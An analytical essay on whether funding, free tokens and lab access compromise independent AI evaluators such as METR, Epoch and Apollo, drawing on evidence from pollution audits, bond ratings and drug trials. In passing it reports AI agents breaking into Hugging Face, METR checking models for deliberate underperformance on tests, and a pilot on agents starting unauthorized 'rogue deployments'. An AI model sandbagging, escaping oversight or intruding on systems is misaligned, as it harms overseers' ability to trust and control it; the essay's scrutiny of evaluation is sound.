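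SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks that accepting free tokens from the labs undoes much of the point of refusing their cash. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main thing labs sell, and that METR could resell its tokens for many millions of dollars, though Gyges is sure it never would. It is probably better to value the gift by what METR would otherwise have spent. If METR would have bought the same tokens, the gift frees that much of its budget for salaries, exactly as cash would. If it would have managed with fewer, the gift is worth less than the list price. Either way, the gift is worth something, so Gyges seems right that METR is not financially independent of the labs.

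How much this matters depends on what the tokens are for. An evaluator needs tokens to test a lab's own model, as a government inspector would, so those tokens are more like a sample than a payment. Tokens for writing code or analyzing data are a subsidy. METR could buy these with donations, though it could not buy access to an unreleased model in the same way. Suppose free tokens made up 2 of the 9 units that access was worth in the earlier illustration of an evaluator deciding whether to publish. If the evaluator bought its own tokens, its expected loss from publishing would fall from 2.7 to 2.1. That is still slightly more than the 2 it would gain, so it would still stay silent.

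METR does not state the dollar value of the tokens. An annual figure for each lab would help readers judge the size of the subsidy and whether METR depends much more on one company than on the others.

### Government contracts

METR lists AISI among its funders and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models under the AI Act. METR advises the office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. The contract gives METR a client that does not sell AI models and some of the formal accountability to government that evaluation nonprofits usually lack.

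Beyond the fee, METR gains from this work if the office adopts methods that METR developed, because labs and other governments will then have more reason to want its help. This gives METR a reason to favor the kind of test it is good at, which may not be the kind a regulator most needs. The contract seems too small to create much financial dependence.

### Fees from labs

Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company, to put evaluators inside the lab. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. If Anthropic spreads its share evenly, it would spend at least $200 million a year, more than 13 times what METR was seeking for 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses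 and testing their safeguards.

A lab that pays an evaluator by the contract can end the relationship by not renewing the contract. Anthropic seems to recognize this problem. It wrote that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. It also said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things evaluators need, which means holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially.

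Accenture might pass this test because of its size. Its revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so even $200 million from Anthropic would be only about 0.3% of that. But the testers work for Faculty, where a team's growth or closure could depend on one such contract. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and a report that frightened those clients could cost it more than the evaluation contract brings in.

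Apollo Research has moved part of the way toward this model. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving the charity that had legally hosted it and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). One reason it gave was growing market demand for its research and evaluations, which it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet at scale. It also set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents.

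Selling both evaluations and monitoring software could give Apollo conflicting incentives. A lab that buys an evaluation would usually prefer a reassuring result, whereas a company that buys monitoring software has to believe that its agents might misbehave. Apollo says it has added governance mechanisms to protect its mission. Keeping the product team separate may also help, but the company's finances still depend on how both teams do.

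### An industry pool

Labs can also put money into a common fund and let someone else choose who gets it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, started the AI Safety Fund that year with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropic donors. The fund pays outside researchers, including some who develop ways to evaluate models.

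Under such an arrangement, a single lab cannot easily punish a researcher for embarrassing it. The arrangement helps less when a finding would hurt all the labs, for instance by strengthening the case for expensive rules. The labs can also let a voluntary fund run out. The sum was modest, smaller than METR's share of the Audacious money.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The case of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, shows what can go wrong when readers do not know that a lab pays for part of an organization's work. In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that it had asked mathematicians to write. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated its FrontierMath paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

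In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained online that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, confirmed that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them.

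None of this proves that OpenAI cheated. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, but this version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the two tests used different sets of problems. The damage was mostly to trust, because people who read about the 25% score in December had thought the benchmark was independent of OpenAI. Some of the mathematicians might have refused to help, or asked for stricter terms, if they had known who was paying.

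Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. It also prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not get, which makes it possible to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the rest. Epoch said it would try to tell contributors to future projects at the outset who was paying and who would see their work, and it now has a public transparency page. These changes address secrecy and access to the answers. Epoch can still accept money from labs, but readers who know about the funding can at least take it into account.

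### Coefficient Giving and its funders' Anthropic shares

Epoch's philanthropic money also traces back to a lab, but less directly. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, shows that Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $4,132,488 in general support in 2025. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, is one of the largest funders of work on AI safety. It also funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators.

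Most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has directed came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The couple give through a foundation called Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own, and the couple work closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

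Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's first investors, in 2021. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, wrote in a social media post that Good Ventures Foundation held the shares, that they were worth more than $7.7 billion by September 2026, and that they made up most of its portfolio. That value is plausible, because investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at around $1 trillion by September 2026. This 16-fold rise would turn $500 million into about $8 billion, or somewhat less after the company issued new shares. Neither account is a filing by the foundation, so it remains uncertain which charity holds the shares and how much of its wealth they represent.

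If a charity does hold the Anthropic shares, Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer profit from them personally, but the amount the charity can give away still rises and falls with their price. In Redwood's case, the donors' interest would not obviously have favored OpenAI, the lab under investigation. OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so a harsh report might even have helped their investment.

Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026 could make this kind of money far more common. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* put the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion and reported that it had pledged 5% of its shares to charity. At that valuation, the pledge is worth $75 billion, more than ten times everything Coefficient has directed so far. The seven co-founders have also said they will give away 80% of their equity. Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff of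 the payments company Stripe estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings together would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and Semafor named Coefficient as one of the two main organizations likely to distribute the money.

These are pledges and forecasts, and evaluators will get only a small part of whatever arrives. But Stan seems right to conclude that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of AI companies. If so, a crash would hurt the labs and their evaluators at the same time. Grantmakers remember the Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose grantees had to return money after FTX collapsed in 2022. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes a more hopeful view, that nobody could claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares even if the AI industry collapsed.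 Evaluators might still not get any more money after a collapse.

### Does METR get money from Coefficient?

METR does not name Coefficient or Good Ventures among its donors. Gyges accepts that METR seems to have mostly cut its tie to Coefficient, which had funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit METR grew out of. But Gyges claims that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient paid for. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

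METR and RAND share funding through Canary, but neither organization's account of it mentions the claimed $10 million from Coefficient. METR attributes its $17 million to the Audacious Project, whose named donors include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott but not Good Ventures. RAND's *Canary* also credits the Audacious Project, and adds that RAND's discretionary funds support related research. METR might have received a separate grant, since its list of donors ends with "many others", but the claim is so far unconfirmed.

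METR has other donors with ties to Anthropic. It lists Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his giving. Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant when it announced its first investment round in 2021. Both may have sold their shares since. Bass goes much too far in saying that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, but an evaluator can avoid Coefficient and still take money from people who have invested in the lab it evaluates.

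### Does a charity in the middle cut the tie?

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the links between AI companies, billionaires, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that had published an open letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside labs. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then set up evaluators, and that staff move between all of these organizations. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid a group called "Cleaner Futures" to oversee them.

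Bak-Coleman thinks the public may reasonably distrust the whole structure even if everyone in it behaves well. He expects some readers to object that the billionaires have moved their shares into charities, but he thinks this misses the point. He takes his test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which asks staff to imagine publishing a conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less.

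Defenders of the evaluators can reply that donors don't write the findings, and Bak-Coleman gives no example of a donor changing one. The evaluator's financial incentive is also rather weak. Suppose a charity does hold $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, and a damning report lowers their price by 1%. The charity loses $77 million. If 1% of its grants would have gone to the evaluator, the evaluator loses $770,000, probably over many years. The lab could do more damage much sooner by ending the evaluator's access.

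A donor has more influence over which evaluators exist at all. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe will tend to fund people who share that fear, and may prefer those who think working closely with labs is the best response, so nobody has to instruct them afterwards. This could bias an evaluator toward alarm about AI in general and toward trust in a particular lab, and the two biases would not cancel out. Experiments and comparisons of published studies are needed to establish whether money changes what researchers find, because a map of grants cannot show this.

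The oil comparison is useful, but it does not distinguish between the kinds of work evaluators do. Many people would accept climate research from a foundation that owned some Shell shares, especially if other scientists could check the data, but fewer would want its grantees to inspect Shell's oil rigs, where outsiders could not check what they saw. Similarly, Coefficient's money seems a smaller problem for Epoch's public research than it would be for an evaluator working inside Anthropic with confidential evidence.

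Another defense is that few other funders exist. Governments and labs can pay, but evaluators would then depend on them, and small donors can hardly cover salaries that compete with the labs'. METR weakens this defense a little, because it has raised at least $17 million from outside the AI industry without naming Coefficient as a donor. A less famous evaluator might not be able to do the same.

METR's ban on gifts from lab employees will probably also become harder to apply as Anthropic's staff begin to give away their shares. The ban stops employees from directing donations to METR, but it does not clearly cover gifts to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR, and METR already accepts money from such funds. METR could ask these funds to keep lab employees' gifts out of its grants, but a fund could easily agree, spend those gifts on something else, and send METR the money this freed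 up.

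## Does the source of payment change what auditors and researchers find?

Researchers in other fields have tested this directly and found that results usually lean toward whoever pays, though the size of the effect varies a lot and part of it can have an innocent explanation. The best test is an experiment in Gujarat, India, where researchers changed pollution auditors' incentives and then checked the auditors' numbers against independent measurements.

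### How pollution audits worked in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

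Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards did little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. The industry sued to have the audits abolished because the regulator ignored them, but lost.

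### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system, which they ran with the regulator, and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose, and the plant could not dismiss the auditor to get a better report or a lower price. Each auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, then made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a second measurement but not where it would happen.

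In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges took similar measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare the pollution auditors reported with the pollution the colleges measured in both groups.

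### False reports and real pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) from their boilers, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found some very clean plants that auditors had reported as barely compliant, probably because writing down a plausible number was cheaper than measuring. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

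The new system cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. It also reduced the average understatement of pollution by about 70%. Some false reporting seems to have continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants they audited under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme. When Duflo and colleagues use only readings that the colleges had checked, the within-firm estimate is about three-quarters as large as the main estimate and not statistically significant.

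About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because of cleaner wastewater. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports apparently changed plants' behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

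### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual reforms, because the plants got them as a package and there were too few plants to test each one separately. All three reforms favor honest reporting. In terms of the earlier illustration of an evaluator deciding whether to publish, random assignment lowers the chance that an honest report loses the auditor business, second measurements raise the chance that a false report is exposed, and the bonus raises the reward for honesty.

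Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without second measurements, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work. If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even an assigned auditor might invent the numbers.

The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but it is a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system after the colleges had checked one of their clients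 there, perhaps because the firms realized that someone might be watching. The comparison within firms rules out extra money alone as the reason auditors became more honest, since a firm had the same bank balance whichever plant it visited.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for changing auditors' incentives as a whole, but much weaker evidence for a central fund alone. That difference matters for proposals to pool AI evaluators' fees. The trial also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun colluding with auditors in a longer one.

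### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A change in the American bond market isolates the effect of payment better, although nobody randomized it. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Financial History (2015) explains that they used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but investors could get the ratings from one another without paying. Moody's switched to charging the borrowers (the issuers) in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For four years, a company could have the same bond rated by Moody's, which it paid, and by S&P, which investors paid.

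*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the issuer's interest rate by around 0.1 percentage points and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

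That average effect is small, but S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general improvement in S&P's methods would not obviously produce this pattern. Another possible cause is that in 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began tying brokers' capital requirements to ratings, which made a good rating more valuable. But the regulator recognized both agencies, so using Moody's as the benchmark should remove most of that effect.

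Still, the convergence does not show which agency had been right. S&P might have been too harsh while it depended on investors, and might have raised its ratings because it learned more once issuers paid it. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues for something like this. An agency under contract to an issuer should get more private information from it, and the study found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits for the issuers.

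Both explanations could be partly true, since an agency can use new information well and still favor its best customers. Later comparisons between agencies are also mixed. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. But Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Agencies also differ in reputation and competence, so these comparisons isolate the effect of payment less well than the 1974 switch does.

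AI evaluators may face the same difficulty, because the lab with the most influence over an evaluator also has the most information to give it. An evaluator that refuses all ties to the lab might be less biased but also less accurate.

Influence can also come through owners, without any fee from the company under review. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated bonds more favorably than S&P did when they came from companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment. An AI evaluator whose donors hold Anthropic shares is in a somewhat similar position, but Moody's shareholders owned part of the agency, whereas a donor's main power is to stop giving.

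### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has by far the most evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

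Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), although Cochrane rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their results, which is a reason to read an evaluator's data as well as its summary.

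The review contains much less evidence on harms, the closest medical equivalent of a dangerous capability. Only four papers compared how often studies with different sponsors found favorable results on harms, and the confidence interval, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to show whether sponsorship matters.

Researchers disagree about what these differences mean. Sponsored studies were about as sound as the others by the usual checks, such as whether a trial assigned patients to treatments properly, and were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). Cochrane concluded that sponsorship causes a bias that these checks miss. But Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, had opposed making funding a standard item in the checks, noting that company trials tend to be the work of highly skilled professionals. Companies might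 also get better results because they choose more promising drugs to test.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) separates these explanations by comparing trials in which different funders tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs against each other. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in only one of three trials with other funding. All of these trials were randomized and blinded.

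Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the alternatives in the trial, when its own manufacturer was involved. Companies also test more effective drugs and pick weaker competitors for them, so skeptics are right that simple comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored trials mix bias with selection. But this selection cannot explain the 49% difference, because Oostrom compared each drug only with itself in trials against the same rival or placebo. The effect was a bit smaller, but still there, after allowing for the fact that companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life.

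Publication bias could explain most of the sponsorship effect, which shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Differences in dosage, trial length and patients explained little. In 2005 leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide a bad result, and the sponsorship effect was smaller afterwards. Other norms changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

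Favorable results are still very common in prominent trials funded by companies. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials with only industry funding favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Doctors probably cite successful trials more often, though, so the most cited trials will overstate the overall success rate.

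Industry-funded studies do not always report more favorable results than other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found favorable results in 47% of animal studies of cholesterol drugs with industry funding and 72% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate results, since a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. AI labs have a similar reason to want accurate private tests of their own models, but their interests change when the results are for publication or for a regulator who might delay a release.

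### Experts who only believed they had a side

In all of these cases the payer could reward a favorable finding, but an experiment with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists suggests that being on one side may be enough to bias findings. Lawyers can choose experts who already favor their side, so comparing testimony from real trials would not show whether taking a side had changed an expert's opinion. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes paying 108 of these experts to score the same offenders on two standard risk scales, after leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense.

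In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 80% of the prosecution group's scores would be above the defense group's average. Other differences were smaller, and the study attributes the effect to only some of the experts.

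This result may be the most relevant one for AI evaluators, because they often have to judge how worrying an ambiguous transcript is. It also suggests that bias can run in either direction. An evaluator who feels hired to help a lab could overstate a model's safety, while one who feels hired to warn the public could overstate its danger. But a courtroom expert knows exactly what the client wants to hear, and a donor to an AI evaluator may be less clear about what it wants.

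### What carries over to AI

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether funding changes what AI evaluators find. The closest studies address other questions. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares papers by funder, but measures who cites them, not whether their results favor the funder. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, warns readers to discount vendor-funded studies, including GitHub's trials of its own product Copilot. It treats METR as an independent source and does not consider whether the free tokens METR receives from labs should weaken that status. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research on language technology, takes its evidence that funding skews results from medicine and nutrition.

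The Gujarat reform is the hardest to copy because it depended on measurements that were easy to repeat. An engineer could return to the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the reading with a legal limit. Some AI tests are almost as easy to repeat. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 60% of a fixed set of programming tasks, a second evaluator with the same model, tasks and settings can check the result. The details of the setup still matter, as o3's two very different scores on FrontierMath showed.

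Many of the risks governments care about most have no settled measure, such as whether a model would deceive its overseers or help a novice make a biological weapon. Two honest evaluators could reach different answers, so a bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator might reward conformity instead of accuracy. Pollution readings also vary from day to day, but Duflo and colleagues could average more than a thousand pairs of readings, while an AI evaluator may publish only a few major reports a year. For these risks, second checks would be better at catching an evaluator that skipped tests or left out logs than one that interpreted its results too favorably.

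Random assignment would also be difficult. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms doing fairly standard work, while only a few organizations can test frontier models, and each has its own specialty. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI better than a new evaluator every year. Even then, more honest reports might not make models safer, because an AI evaluator's report often has no legal effect, whereas Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity.

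Evaluators of AI labs also face a problem of access that the engineering colleges did not, since the regulator's backing got the colleges into the factories. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control much of the data that outsiders need to study their products, while also funding much of the research. A second evaluator can check the first only if the lab gives both of them access.

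The lesson from drug trials is easier to apply because it doesn't require agreement about how to measure deception. An evaluator could register each test before running it, and later publish the result or explain why it had not. Readers could then count the missing reports. But a lab would have to accept that outsiders know a test took place.

Researchers could also repeat the forensic experiment fairly cheaply with AI evaluators. They would give a few dozen evaluators the same transcripts from a model, tell some that the lab had commissioned the review and others that a group campaigning for stricter rules had, and compare their risk ratings. Ideally, a third group would be told nothing about the client, because otherwise a gap between the first two groups would not show which group's ratings had shifted.

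## What do evaluators give up in return for access?

An evaluator that takes no fee from a lab still needs the lab's models, documents and staff time. In return, it mostly gives up control over what it publishes. The terms have improved for evaluators since 2025, because some labs no longer insist on approving reports. But labs can still remove facts from those reports, and an evaluator that sees more of a lab's secrets can have more of its best evidence removed.

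### From approving reports to redacting them

Some of METR's earlier agreements with labs required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. A lab with that power can block a report or delay it until the evaluator changes the wording, and the public may never learn that the report existed.

By mid-2025, METR was getting information from OpenAI as well as a model to test. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. But METR was relying on OpenAI's own account, so the answers helped only as far as METR could trust the company.

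Anthropic tried a different arrangement that autumn. It wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own, and gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both versions can tell readers whether the redacted passages would change their minds. In March METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. It published separate reviews of the version Anthropic had finished on February 11 and a revision it received on March 3, so readers could see what had changed.

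METR used the same two-review format in May for its most critical assessment of Anthropic up to then. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's evidence adequately supported this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests of the model. It told readers to rely on its original review, which covered Anthropic's original text, rather than the updated review.

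METR acknowledged a limit of this kind of review in the updated version. Anthropic's case depended substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring, but METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of its report.

### Four labs and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The labs also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving.

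METR then wrote a private report for each lab. Each lab decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and released it in May. A week before the planned release, it sent the labs a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. No lab had the right to approve the final text. METR also assessed companies instead of individual models and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so a lab could not use a launch date to cut the work short.

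METR conceded a good deal in return, and wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". A lab could leave without explanation at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information, and METR would not tell anyone. The lab could apparently read its private report before deciding whether to stay. If a fifth lab had joined, received the worst report, and left, readers would have seen the same four names and had no way of knowing. There is no sign that this happened, but labs that can accept their results are more likely to stay in such an exercise. METR offered the exit to protect its relationships with the labs, and without it the pilot might have had fewer participants.

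Redactions were also hard for readers to detect, because METR mentioned them only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it called subjective. The labs removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction.

Skeptics are most likely to worry about METR's admission that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim about a lab when the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the assessment. A careful editor might cut such a claim anyway, but METR did not say whether it also cut equally weak claims that flattered the labs. If it cut only the unflattering ones, the report would lean slightly toward the labs even if every sentence in it were true.

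METR also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. This may have made the companies more candid, since none had to worry that a rival would advertise a better result. But a government deciding which lab to inspect first or a company choosing an AI supplier would want that comparison. Comparisons would also have let readers check whether METR favored any company.

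METR said it made these choices because it needs strong working relationships with the labs, and that it stood by its claims and conclusions. It also recommended clearer standards for what labs must disclose to assessors and the public. METR deserves credit for disclosing its concessions, because an outsider could not have discovered most of them. But it does not say which claims it dropped, so readers still have to trust its view that none of them mattered much.

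### METR's terms at Anthropic

The four-lab pilot was temporary. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and on October 15 the company announced that it had started doing so with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and space to work. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analyses. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

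Anthropic justified the arrangement by saying it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety. It said some of the information could help people with malicious aims, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It instead lets evaluators see this material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. It is also working with SecureBio, another nonprofit, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

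METR's biggest project at Anthropic had begun two months before this announcement. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic supplied data on several stages of training, scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI helped its staff, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

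Anthropic could decline individual requests, although *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. In that respect it had less access than in the four-lab pilot, and it had to take the models' scores from Anthropic's records.

### The missing evidence

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate.

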